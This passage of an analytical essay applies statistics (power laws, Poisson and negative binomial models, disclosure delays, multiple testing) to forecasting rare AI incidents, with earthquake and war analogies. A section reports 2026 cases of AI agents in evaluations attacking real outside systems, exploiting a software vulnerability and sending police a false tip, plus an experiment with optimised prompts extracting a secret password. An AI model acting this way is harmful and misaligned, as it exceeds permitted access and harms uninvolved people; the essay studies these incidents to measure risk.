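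Each forecast extended over at most about three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. Ten scores are also so few that even the best estimator of the slope would have a standard error of roughly a third of the slope.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) randomly split 7,725 harmful queries and used risk estimates from 30% of them to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but they extrapolated only to a group little more than twice as large as the first. The queries also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so the two groups may have contained versions of the same questions.

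In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran a harder test on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 later ones, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but several others were worse.

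When a forecast is based on a straight line fitted to the highest test scores, random variation among those scores usually makes it too high. If the true relationship is a curve, the line can miss in either direction. The forecast is too low when later prompts include a rare, dangerous kind that was missing from the test. Prompts from different sources can add further error. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that estimates of rare behaviour varied substantially with the choice of prompts.

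### When large events have a different cause

The main objection to severity laws is that the worst events may have different causes from the small ones. An AI agent escaping its developer's control differs in kind from a voice-cloning scam, so a catalogue of scams may not help us estimate how often agents escape.

Schwarzer and Niekum created this problem in an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts used ordinary tricks to extract it, but 0.32% contained text that a search algorithm had optimised to break the model. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 would almost certainly contain at least one. Results from the ordinary prompts gave little indication of how well the optimised ones could work.

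AI incidents could have the same structure. Suppose ordinary incidents follow a law with a slope of 1 and produce an average of one billion-dollar incident a decade, while a separate cause produces another one a decade and no small incidents. The true rate is then two a decade, but the separate cause adds only about one incident in ten years to the 1,000 ordinary ones above $1 million. The slope would barely change, and the five-and-a-half-year test would usually favour the forecaster who said one a decade.

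According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the share of AI incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. A slope estimated from recent incidents would therefore describe deepfake fraud much better than it would describe failures of autonomous agents.

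Seismologists similarly disagree about whether faults tend to produce earthquakes of a characteristic size. One Italian forecast predicted extra earthquakes at several such magnitudes, but the largest earthquakes fell between them, and the forecast failed the magnitude test over 106 years. A smooth law relating earthquake frequency to magnitude did better. This is some evidence for treating Italy's large and small earthquakes alike, although the forecast that failed over 106 years passed over 57. The Italian result gives no reason to assume that AI incidents share a single cause.

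A severity law can be useful even if it is wrong. It predicts how many large incidents ordinary causes should produce, so an excess would point to another cause. In the example with 200 incidents, a pair of billion-dollar incidents in two years would have a probability of 1.8% if the slope were exactly 1. At the shallow end of the slope's 95% interval, the probability would be 10%, and it would take three incidents to bring it below 5%. The test can therefore detect a separate cause, but only after that cause has produced several disasters.

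Researchers can look for separate causes earlier by fitting a separate power law to each kind of incident, but each fit then has a smaller sample. If only 20 of the 200 incidents involved autonomous agents, researchers could use their slope to predict the frequency of incidents 1,000 times as severe only to within a factor of about 20. If a cause produces no small incidents, forecasters can't estimate a slope and would have to count its large incidents instead.

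## Clusters and quiet periods

Rare serious incidents can cluster or be separated by long gaps even when their rate has not changed. People who look for meaning in the dates may therefore see three incidents in two years as the start of a wave, or fifteen years without one as progress.

### Waiting times at a constant rate

In the Poisson model, the probability of no incident in t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate. That is also the probability that the wait for the next incident lasts longer than t, so the wait is shorter than t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). This is the exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ, or ten years for the forecaster who expects one serious incident a decade, but individual waits vary widely:

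| Wait for the next incident | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 26% |
| Under 7 years | 50% |
| Over 10 years | 37% |
| Over 20 years | 14% |
| Over 30 years | 5% |

Short waits are the most common, so incidents often come in runs. A few very long waits bring the average up to ten years.

If incidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, a quiet spell does not make the next one overdue. After s years without an incident, the probability of t more quiet years is e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt), the same as it was at the start. With λ = 0.1, the average remaining wait after 20 quiet years is still ten years.

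Randomly timed incidents are spaced much less evenly than most people expect. Suppose ten incidents occur in a century at a constant rate, so that each is equally likely to fall in any decade. The chance that every decade has exactly one is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. On average, 3.5 decades have no incidents, and there is a 60% chance that at least one decade has three or more. The century would therefore probably contain both an apparent wave and an apparent lull, even though the underlying rate never changed.

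A test for real clustering has to find runs and gaps more extreme than these. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of observed waits shorter than each length t with the expected share, 1 − e^(−λt), and uses the largest difference between the two. A count test divides the record into equal periods and checks whether too many are empty or crowded.

### The great earthquakes of 2004 to 2011

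Three earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more struck Kamchatka, Chile and Alaska between 1952 and 1964. The next was off Sumatra in December 2004. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 in Chile followed in February 2010, and one of magnitude 9.0 in Japan in March 2011. Some researchers proposed that the largest earthquakes cluster in time across the whole planet.

The long gap is weak evidence for that idea. If five magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred at random times over 110 years, there would be a 60% chance of a quiet stretch of 40 years or more somewhere in the record.

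*Power of earthquake cluster detection tests* (Dimer de Oliveira, 2018) summarises two 2011 papers that tested the idea more carefully. In one of them, Michael used three tests. He found that the waits between the largest earthquakes were consistent with an exponential distribution, with P values as low as 0.12, and that the timing of these earthquakes was not correlated with that of smaller ones. For the third test, he examined seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size that the very largest events dominate. Earlier researchers had fixed the number of earthquakes in their simulations. When Michael let that number vary as a Poisson count, about half of his simulated records showed clustering in the release of seismic moment.

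Shearer and Stark used other tests and reached the same conclusion. For earthquakes above magnitude 8, one of their tests gave P values between 0.25 and 0.35, depending on how they removed aftershocks.

Dimer de Oliveira asked how often such tests would detect clustering if it existed. He simulated 10,000 records of 110 years each, using a process that was clustered by design. In his main example, clusters began at random, about three times a century. Each lasted 15 years and produced earthquakes at a rate of four a decade. Nothing happened between clusters. The records averaged about 13 earthquakes, and every test used a false-alarm rate of 5%:

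| Test | Chance of detecting the clusters |
|---|---|
| Counts per period | about 20% |
| Waits between earthquakes | about 40% |
| Waits spanning several earthquakes, average rate assumed known | 70–80% |

The best test reached 80% when the null model used the simulated process's true long-run rate, which researchers rarely know, and fell to about 70% when that rate was set too high. Researchers would have to estimate the rate from the same 110 years, which may contain more or fewer clusters than usual. The simulated clusters were also unrealistically easy to see because no earthquakes occurred between them.

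The waiting-time test fails to reject the Poisson model for 95% of Poisson records and 60% of clustered ones, so a failure to reject favours the Poisson model by 1.6 to 1. That would raise a 50% prior probability for the Poisson model to 61%. With the best test, the same result would favour the Poisson model by between 3 to 1 and 5 to 1.

Michael's analysis and Shearer and Stark's both showed that the earthquake record can be explained without clustering. Dimer de Oliveira showed that a short record could easily hide clustering, but he did not claim that it was real. His criticism applies most strongly to Michael's test of waits between magnitude 9 earthquakes, which used only about five waits. It applies less to Shearer and Stark's result for magnitude 8, because those earthquakes occurred 0.7 to 0.8 times a year, several times the rate in any of his simulations. Their larger sample would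 probably have revealed clusters as strong as those he simulated, though it could still miss clusters confined to the few largest earthquakes.

### Large wars since 1945

There have been relatively few large wars between states since the Second World War, a quiet period known as the long peace. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether it could have arisen by chance.

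His null model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, who proposed in the first half of the twentieth century that wars begin at a constant rate and that their sizes follow a power law, like the severity law for AI incidents in the previous section. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found both parts plausible for the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Among the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the slope of the severity law was 0.53, so wars ten times as deadly were only 3.4 times rarer.

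The evidence for a constant rate of new wars is weaker than that for the power law. The longest gap between the starts of wars was 18 years. With an average gap of 1.91 years, a constant-rate process would produce a gap that long in only about one history in 100. Clauset's test had a P value of 0.13, but he fitted the distribution only to gaps of at least a year. This excludes wars that began in the same year as the previous one, and clustering would be easiest to see among those wars.

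For the long peace, he counted the largest quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths:

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

His simplest simulation kept the year in which each war began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. The same size could be drawn more than once, so a simulated history might have two wars as deadly as the Second World War, or none. In 62% of the simulated histories, some 64-year period had five or fewer large wars. About 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

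The 62% figure counts a quiet period anywhere in the record. The result would be more striking if the tester had chosen 1940 as the dividing line in advance. At a constant rate, each of the 24 large wars would have a 64 in 181 chance of falling in 1940–2003. Five or fewer would fall there 10% of the time, which is still above the usual 5% limit.

The record also contains too few large wars to rule out a substantial decline. In a test of how the 24 wars divide between the two periods, keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% means concluding that the rate fell only if four or fewer wars came after 1939. If the true rate had halved, the test would detect the change only 39% of the time. The observed counts favour a halved rate over an unchanged one by 3.3 to 1, although that comparison uses a date and size of change suggested by the data.

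Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003, assuming that real large wars continued at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. It would take about 100 years for 95% of the simulated histories to accumulate more large wars than the real one. If no large wars occurred after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. Across the models in Clauset's 2018 paper, the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

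The square-root formula for rate tests gives a similar answer. At 80% power, it takes about 216 years to distinguish a rate of one large war every 12.8 years from the whole-record average of one every 7.5 years, and only 64 of those 216 years had passed by 2003.

Clauset accepts that the small sample reduces the power of any test. His models cannot rule out a change after 1945, but he argues that it cannot have been dramatic. Civil wars were about three times as numerous, but he left them out because they have different causes and are usually smaller. He also chose not to divide deaths by world population. Population has grown so fast that this would nearly always produce an apparent decline, and he sees little evidence that war deaths rise in proportion to it.

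### The reply from Oslo

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, reached a different conclusion from almost the same data. They looked for a change-point, a date after which the sizes of wars follow a different distribution. Cunen (2018), in *Wars and Whales*, explains the method:

1. Choose a possible break, and fit one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it.
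2. Repeat this for every possible break, and select the one that makes the recorded sizes most probable.
3. Simulate many records from the fitted distributions to see how far chance could move the estimated date.
4. Use further simulations to estimate the size of the change, allowing for uncertainty about its date.

The best estimate for the date of the break was 1950, the year the Korean War began. The upper quartile of battle deaths, the level that a quarter of wars exceed, was much lower after the break. The fall was statistically significant, but its date was very uncertain. The group's first analysis had favoured 1965, as the Peace Research Institute Oslo reported in *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*.

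The disagreement comes partly from the methods' different assumptions. Clauset tested whether the record would be surprising if nothing had changed. The Oslo method assumes that exactly one change occurred and estimates its date and size. It returns a date even if there was no change, as Cunen acknowledges. She recommends always estimating the size of the change as well as the date, and writes that the group should perhaps have first tested whether the whole series was uniform.

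Clauset and the Oslo group also measured different things. Clauset counted how often wars crossed a threshold, so a war with 30,000 deaths counted the same as one with 16 million. The Oslo group compared the full distribution of sizes and did not test how often wars began. If wars became less deadly but no less frequent, the Oslo group's method could detect the change among wars that Clauset's count treated alike.

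Chance alone can produce a large fall in the upper quartile. If nothing changed, the 95 wars split evenly into two groups, and the slope of the severity law near the quartile was 0.53, then the two upper quartiles would differ by a factor of at most about 3.7 in 95% of cases. This calculation assumes a break chosen in advance, and searching for the best break makes a large difference more likely. The Oslo method allows for that search only on the assumption that a real break exists.

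Cunen did not know whether the disagreement came from the two sides' distributions or from their tests. She planned to find out by running Clauset's tests with her group's distributions. She also noted that a model with one abrupt break cannot represent gradual change, cycles or several breaks.

Several breaks may well be closer to the truth. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994. Clauset's counts fit the idea that the world wars were the exception. Nine large wars began in the 91 years before 1914, about one every ten years, compared with one every 12.8 years after 1939. The long peace looks much less unusual compared with the nineteenth century than with the whole period from 1823 to 1939.

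The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. There have been too few large wars to tell whether their rate has halved or stayed the same. The sizes of wars give some evidence of a decline, but its date is uncertain. Neither result justifies confidence that the risk of a very large war has fallen or that it has stayed the same.

### Overdispersion

Most earthquakes cluster because one earthquake can trigger others. Their counts are therefore overdispersed, which means they vary more than a Poisson model predicts. In that model the variance of a count equals its mean, so the ratio of variance to mean is a simple measure of the extra variation.

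In *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California*, Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues (2018) expected 33.55 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above every five years. A Poisson model would give a standard deviation of 5.8. Records going back to 1932 gave a variance of about 368, 11 times the mean, and a standard deviation of 19.

They then compared the forecast with 24 overlapping five-year periods, the first starting in 1981 and the last in 2004. It failed in ten of them. Periods that included the magnitude 7.3 Landers earthquake of 1992 had too many earthquakes, and some around 1999 to 2003 had too few. No single Poisson forecast, whatever its expected number, could pass in all 24 periods, or even in 95% of them, because a forecast high enough for the busy periods would have been too high for the quiet ones.

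The usual alternative is the negative binomial model, which has a second parameter for the extra variation. The probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = [r(r + 1)…(r + k − 1) / k!] × ν^r × (1 − ν)^k

where r is positive and ν is between 0 and 1. For k = 0, the term in square brackets is 1. The mean is μ = r(1 − ν)/ν and the variance is μ + μ²/r. When r is very large, the extra term almost disappears and the model becomes a Poisson model. One way to produce a negative binomial count is to let the rate vary between periods according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, and then draw a Poisson count at each period's rate.

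For California, r was about 3.4 and ν about 0.09. The 95% range for a five-year count widened from roughly 23–45 earthquakes to roughly 7–80, and the new forecast passed in all 24 periods. The negative binomial model also fitted the longer record far better. It scored 130.4 on the Akaike Information Criterion, against 246.1 for the Poisson model. Lower scores are better, and the criterion penalises extra parameters.

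Passing all 24 tests is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team set the range using much of the same data. The range of 7 to 80 is also so wide that most five-year counts would fall inside it even if the true average were 50% higher than forecast.

Werner and colleagues call the negative binomial model a quick solution to a deeper problem. It describes how much the counts vary but not when the busy periods will come. They prefer a model in which each earthquake temporarily raises the rate of others. A Poisson forecast seems adequate for main shocks alone, but they point out that researchers can identify these only afterwards, and partly by judgement.

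### What clustering costs

The effect on a test is easiest to see when groups all have the same size. Suppose serious AI incidents always come in fives because one faulty model causes harm in five places at once. If the groups follow a Poisson model with mean m, the number of incidents has a mean of 5m and a variance of 25m. The variance is five times the mean, so a test needs about five times as many expected incidents to be equally reliable. For the two forecasters who expect one and two incidents a decade, the test grows from about 90 years to about 450:

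| | Independent incidents | Incidents in fives |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per year, lower and higher forecast | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Independent events per year | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| Independent events needed under the lower forecast | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Incidents needed under the lower forecast | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| Years needed | 91 | 455 |

Counting each group once would not shorten the test. The forecasters would need only nine expected groups instead of 45 expected incidents, but under the lower forecast a group comes along only once every 50 years, so nine groups would still take about 450 years. The test would be shorter only if groups were as frequent as the forecasters had expected single incidents to be, which would mean five times as many incidents.

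Ignoring the grouping keeps the test short but makes it unreliable. In the 90-year test, 15 incidents are enough to reject the lower forecast. If incidents come in fives, three groups are enough. The lower forecast implies an average of 1.8 groups in 90 years, so even if it were correct, three or more would occur 27% of the time, giving a false-alarm rate of 27% instead of the intended 5%.

Groups of unequal size lengthen the test further. The ratio of variance to mean is the average of the squared group sizes divided by the average group size. If nine groups in ten contain a single incident and the tenth contains 41, the average is still five, but the ratio is about 34, and a test that counted incidents would need roughly 3,000 years. Counting groups instead removes the variation in their sizes and brings the test back to about 450 years, but it would miss a change that made the groups larger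 without making them more frequent.

Overdispersion adds less time to a test when events are common. At California's average rate, a Poisson test for a doubled rate would take about 16 months. With 11 times the variance, it would take about 15 years, provided the clusters were independent of each other. Growth in use would also reduce the time that overdispersion adds to tests of AI incidents. If use doubled every year and incidents per use stayed constant, the 455-year test would take 8.3 years, compared with six years if incidents were independent.

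The forecasters cannot reliably estimate how large the groups are from a short record. With ten independent incidents spread over ten decades, the ratio of variance to mean would typically fall between 0.3 and 2.1. Moderate clustering would often go unnoticed, as it did in Dimer de Oliveira's count test. A high ratio would not prove that incidents shared a cause, because a company that disclosed several unrelated incidents on one day would create the same pattern if the catalogue used disclosure dates. The forecasters therefore need to state in advance which incidents they expect to share a cause, and investigators have to check whether those incidents did.

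Grouping also makes a quiet period less reassuring. Thirty years without an incident are enough to exclude an average rate of one a decade if incidents are independent. If they come in groups of five at the same average rate, a quiet period that long has a 55% probability, and excluding the rate takes 150 quiet years.

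## Checking whether the pattern was made by the way it was found

Incidents can appear to cluster because people found them together, even if they happened months apart. This is a selection artefact, a pattern produced by how people found, reported or chose the events rather than by how they occurred. For example, between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that AI agents had acted without permission on real outside systems during tests.

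### How one disclosure led to the next

OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents involving six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation.

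On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial pass flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

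Anthropic disclosed a further batch of incidents on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of action that the company considers significantly less severe, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In one case, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police department said Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

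| Incident | Happened | Found | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs), Claude Mythos 5 (one) and an internal model (one) | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Suppose we test whether the four severe incidents cluster by month of publication. If each were equally likely to be published in any of the nine months from January to September, independently of the others, at least three would share a month only 4.5% of the time. The test would therefore reject this null model at the 5% level. That rejection would be correct, because a single search found three of the four incidents and their publication dates were therefore not independent, but it isn't evidence that the incidents themselves had become more frequent.

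The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that disclosures by two laboratories in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The disclosures were also not independent observations, because OpenAI's prompted the search that led to Anthropic's. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, a catalogue built from news reports might therefore still include none of Anthropic's incidents.

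It is useful to compare the number of incidents found with the effort spent searching. Between July and September, the number of transcripts Anthropic searched grew about 3,400-fold, while the number of severe incidents rose from three to four. Searching the same records further would probably add few severe cases. The number of milder cases probably depends much more on where the company looks and what it considers worth reporting. The White House said Anthropic had discovered several of the October cases in late September (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*).

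The large scan could still have missed incidents. It found all four known incidents again, but a scan that catches only 47% of severe incidents would find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what those four looked like, so the scan may be worse at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

METR's investigation should eventually provide an outside check. Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was separate from this investigation and covered the use of AI in the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The count of four is therefore still based on Anthropic's own searches.

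### Seven runs, four incidents or one cause

All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

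The choice of what to count greatly affects the uncertainty. The lower end of a 95% Poisson interval is the expected count at which a result this high or higher has a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the expected count at which a result this low or lower does. For this case, the intervals are:

| What the tester counts | Count | 95% interval for the expected count | Upper end divided by lower |
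|---|---|---|---|
| Runs found in July | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 6 |
| All runs | 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 5 |
| Incidents | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| Shared causes | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |

Four of the six runs used the same model in the same evaluation against the same target, so the six are not independent. Treating them as independent gives a rate between one in 64,000 runs and one in 11,000, but that interval is much too narrow.

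Counting the misconfiguration as one event gives an interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it also changes the relevant exposure from the number of runs to the number of separately configured test environments. Running one faulty environment another 10,000 times might produce more incidents, but it would provide almost no information about how often partners leave a connection open.

For other questions, a count of one is too low. The misconfiguration explains why the models could reach the internet, but not what they did once connected. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A forecast about model behaviour depends on how often a model attacks when it has an open connection. The exposure for such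 a forecast is the number of runs with an open connection, including those in which nothing went wrong.

The failure rate in a particular situation can be very different from the raw ratio, which here is six in 141,006, or 0.004%. When Anthropic recreated a misconfigured evaluation in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. None of these figures is a general failure rate. The 0.004% averages over evaluations that gave Claude very different opportunities to do harm, while the 80% and 30% come from situations that Anthropic built to provoke the behaviour.

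Seven runs in 481 million transcripts is one in 69 million, about 2,900 times lower than six in 141,006. The larger scan's raw ratio looks even more reassuring almost entirely because its denominator includes many non-cyber evaluations, training environments and logs of subordinate agents.

Incidents at other organisations provide some independent evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability. With Anthropic's four, there are six incidents and three different routes to the internet. The three routes are not entirely independent, because Mythos 5 was involved in two of them. Incidents at different companies may not be independent either, since The Next Web had earlier reported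 "three breaches, three labs, one vendor".

The wording of a forecast also affects which incidents count. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that, according to Anthropic, its models did not "escape" their test environment. Of these six incidents, a forecast of AI escapes might count only OpenAI's.

### Incidents that nobody has disclosed yet

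Delays in disclosure have the opposite effect to a look-back search. They make recent months look quiet.

Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The ledger held 59 incidents on 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026, and the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The count comes from a company that benefits from attention to the problem. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, so a tester would struggle to rule out a shared cause for the other 45 or so.

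To see what a 70-day median does to recent counts, suppose delays follow the exponential distribution, the one that describes waits between Poisson events. The share of incidents disclosed within d days is then 1 − 2^(−d/70). Averaging over each 30-day period gives the middle column below:

| When the incidents happened | Share disclosed so far, median delay 70 days | Share disclosed so far, median delay 100 days |
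|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days | 13% | 10% |
| 30–60 days ago | 36% | 27% |
| 60–90 days ago | 52% | 40% |
| 90–120 days ago | 65% | 52% |
| 120–150 days ago | 74% | 61% |
| 150–180 days ago | 80% | 68% |

If ten incidents happened in every period and the median delay was 70 days, the record would contain about eight from the oldest period and one from the latest. A plot of those counts would show a steep decline, even though the rate had not changed.

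The obvious correction is to divide each count by the share disclosed so far. For the latest period, this multiplies both the count and its noise by more than seven. If two incidents from that period were public, the corrected estimate would be 15, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 54.

Adjusting the forecast is safer than adjusting the observed count. If incidents follow a Poisson model and are disclosed independently of each other, the disclosed incidents also follow a Poisson model, and their expected count is the original expected count multiplied by the share disclosed. Over the six periods in the table, the shares in the middle column add up to 3.2, so a forecaster who expects ten incidents per period should expect 32 of the 60 to be public by now. A test can compare 32 with the number actually disclosed, but it has only about half as much information as a complete record would provide.

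The 70-day median is probably too short, because the ledger includes delays only for incidents that have been disclosed. An incident from September 2026 that takes a year to be disclosed was not in the October count. If incidents occurred evenly over the ledger's 15 months and delays are exponentially distributed, a true median of about 100 days would produce an observed median of 70. A 100-day median reduces the six periods to the equivalent of 2.6 complete ones, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

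A method that insurers use for late claims, known as the chain ladder, avoids much of this bias:

1. Take all incidents that happened at least 60 days ago. Of those disclosed within 60 days, calculate the share disclosed within 30.
2. Take all incidents that happened at least 90 days ago. Of those disclosed within 90 days, calculate the share disclosed within 60.
3. Continue until further disclosures are very rare.
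4. Multiply the shares together to estimate what fraction of all incidents becomes public within 30 days.

Each step compares only incidents that have had the same time to become public. The method still assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and a look-back search breaks that assumption. Before July 2026, no one could have predicted from Anthropic's past delays that three incidents were about to appear on one day. The January incident took more than seven months to become public, and for nearly all of that time the company didn't know about it. A tester should record the date of each large search and analyse the incidents it found separately from the rest.

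Delays and search effort can also push the same month's count in opposite directions. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, another collection from the AI industry, which held 354 records on 23 September 2026. That month was already its busiest, with 51 records, while the previous eight months averaged about 23. A Poisson count with that mean has a standard deviation of less than five, so chance alone is a very poor explanation for the increase.

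September may also stand out because of how the archive was compiled. The archive opened on 24 September, so its compilers may have looked hardest at the most recent news. It also includes research and policy developments, and only 127 of its 354 records involve confirmed damage. Further research may add records to earlier months, as Mynavi News notes, which would make September stand out less. To find out whether harmful incidents increased, a tester would have to count only the records with confirmed damage, by date of occurrence, after waiting for late records to be added.

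### Searching until something looks unusual

An analyst who looks for enough patterns will find striking ones even in a complete and correctly dated record. Suppose the analyst has two catalogues, can date incidents by occurrence or disclosure, and divides them into five kinds of harm. That makes 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 possible tests for a rise. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of giving no alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no alarm at all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

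These 20 tests would overlap because many of the same incidents appear in both catalogues. The chance of a false alarm would usually be lower than 64%, but how much lower depends on the overlap.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests is then allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are related. The correction requires much longer tests. For two forecasters who expect one and two incidents a decade, the square-root formula gives a test of about 194 years instead of 90. The correction also works only if the analyst counts every test, including those that looked uninteresting and were left out of the published report.

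Choosing a time window after seeing the data is a less obvious way of running many tests. Suppose a catalogue has averaged 0.5 serious incidents a month for 24 months, and five of them fell within three months. At that rate, three months would contain 1.5 incidents on average, and a Poisson count with that mean is five or more 1.9% of the time. That would be the correct P value if the tester had named those three months in advance. If the tester noticed the cluster first, the P value should be the probability that at least one three-month window in the two years would contain five or more incidents.

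An approximation by the Swedish statistician Sven Erick Alm answers it. Imagine sliding a three-month window along the record:

1. The window starts at the beginning of the record. The chance that it contains four incidents or fewer is 98.1%.
2. As it slides over the other 21 months, its count can reach five only when a new incident enters while it already contains exactly four. An average of 10.5 incidents enter, and the Poisson probability of exactly four is 4.7%, so this happens 10.5 × 0.047 = 0.49 times on average.
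3. Some of those occasions belong to the same cluster, because the window can lose one incident and gain another soon afterwards. Alm's correction for this is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7, where 1.5 is the expected count and 5 is the threshold. That leaves 0.346 separate clusters on average.
4. Treating the clusters as Poisson events, the chance of none is e^(−0.346), or 70.8%. Multiplying by the 98.1% from the start of the record gives 69.4%.

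A record with a constant rate therefore has about a 31% chance of containing at least one such window, even though the cluster seemed to have a probability of 1 in 50.

The next table compares this with a tester who looks only at the eight calendar quarters:

| Incidents in three months | Window named in advance | Any of eight calendar quarters | Any three-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 14% | 31% |
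| 6 or more | 0.4% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 7 or more | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

A tester who searches every three-month window needs a threshold of seven incidents instead of five to keep the false-alarm rate below 5%. This makes real surges harder to detect. If the rate tripled for three months, those months would contain five or more incidents 47% of the time but seven or more only 17% of the time. A tester who also tried windows of one, two and six months would need an even higher threshold.

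Alm's calculation assumes independent incidents. If several share a cause, overdispersion makes crowded windows more common still, and 31% is too low.

### An earthquake prediction that depended on its first two successes

In 2003, a group led by Vladimir Keilis-Borok at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew international attention by claiming to have predicted two large earthquakes, off Hokkaido in Japan and near San Simeon in California. Their algorithm, Reverse Tracing of Precursors, looked for chains of small earthquakes that might precede a large one. The group then predicted an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more in the southern Californian desert by 5 September 2004, but none occurred.

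One failure does not refute a method that isn't claimed to be infallible, so in *Risk and return* (2010), Zechar and Zhuang examined the algorithm's longer record. They estimated, without using the algorithm, how likely an earthquake was in each alarm area, and gave more credit for successes that had been less likely. This mattered because a large, long alarm has a good chance of succeeding by luck, and the alarm areas varied greatly in size and the algorithm could extend an alarm in both time and space.

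The algorithm showed statistically significant skill when its two famous successes were counted, but its predictions were marginally unsuccessful without them. Zechar and Zhuang believed that the group had not rigorously specified those two predictions before the earthquakes, though Zechar and Zhuang acknowledged that this was contentious. A written record with exact areas, dates and magnitudes would have settled the question in 2003.

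Claims about AI incidents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone notices a surge in incidents in the summer of 2026 and proposes an explanation. If they then count that summer as evidence for the explanation, they are testing it on the same data that suggested it.

### Checks for a claimed pattern

1. Fix the rule. Besides the details that any testable forecast needs, write down the length of the window and how to treat the results of look-back searches. If the pattern has already been found, list every other catalogue, category and window that anyone tried along the way.

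2. Repeat the whole search on simulated data. Generate perhaps 1,000 records from the null model, including any shared causes and disclosure delays, and search each one exactly as the real record was searched. Keep the most striking result from each. If 310 of the 1,000 contain a cluster at least as striking as the real one, the P value for the search is 31%, whatever the P value for the chosen window.

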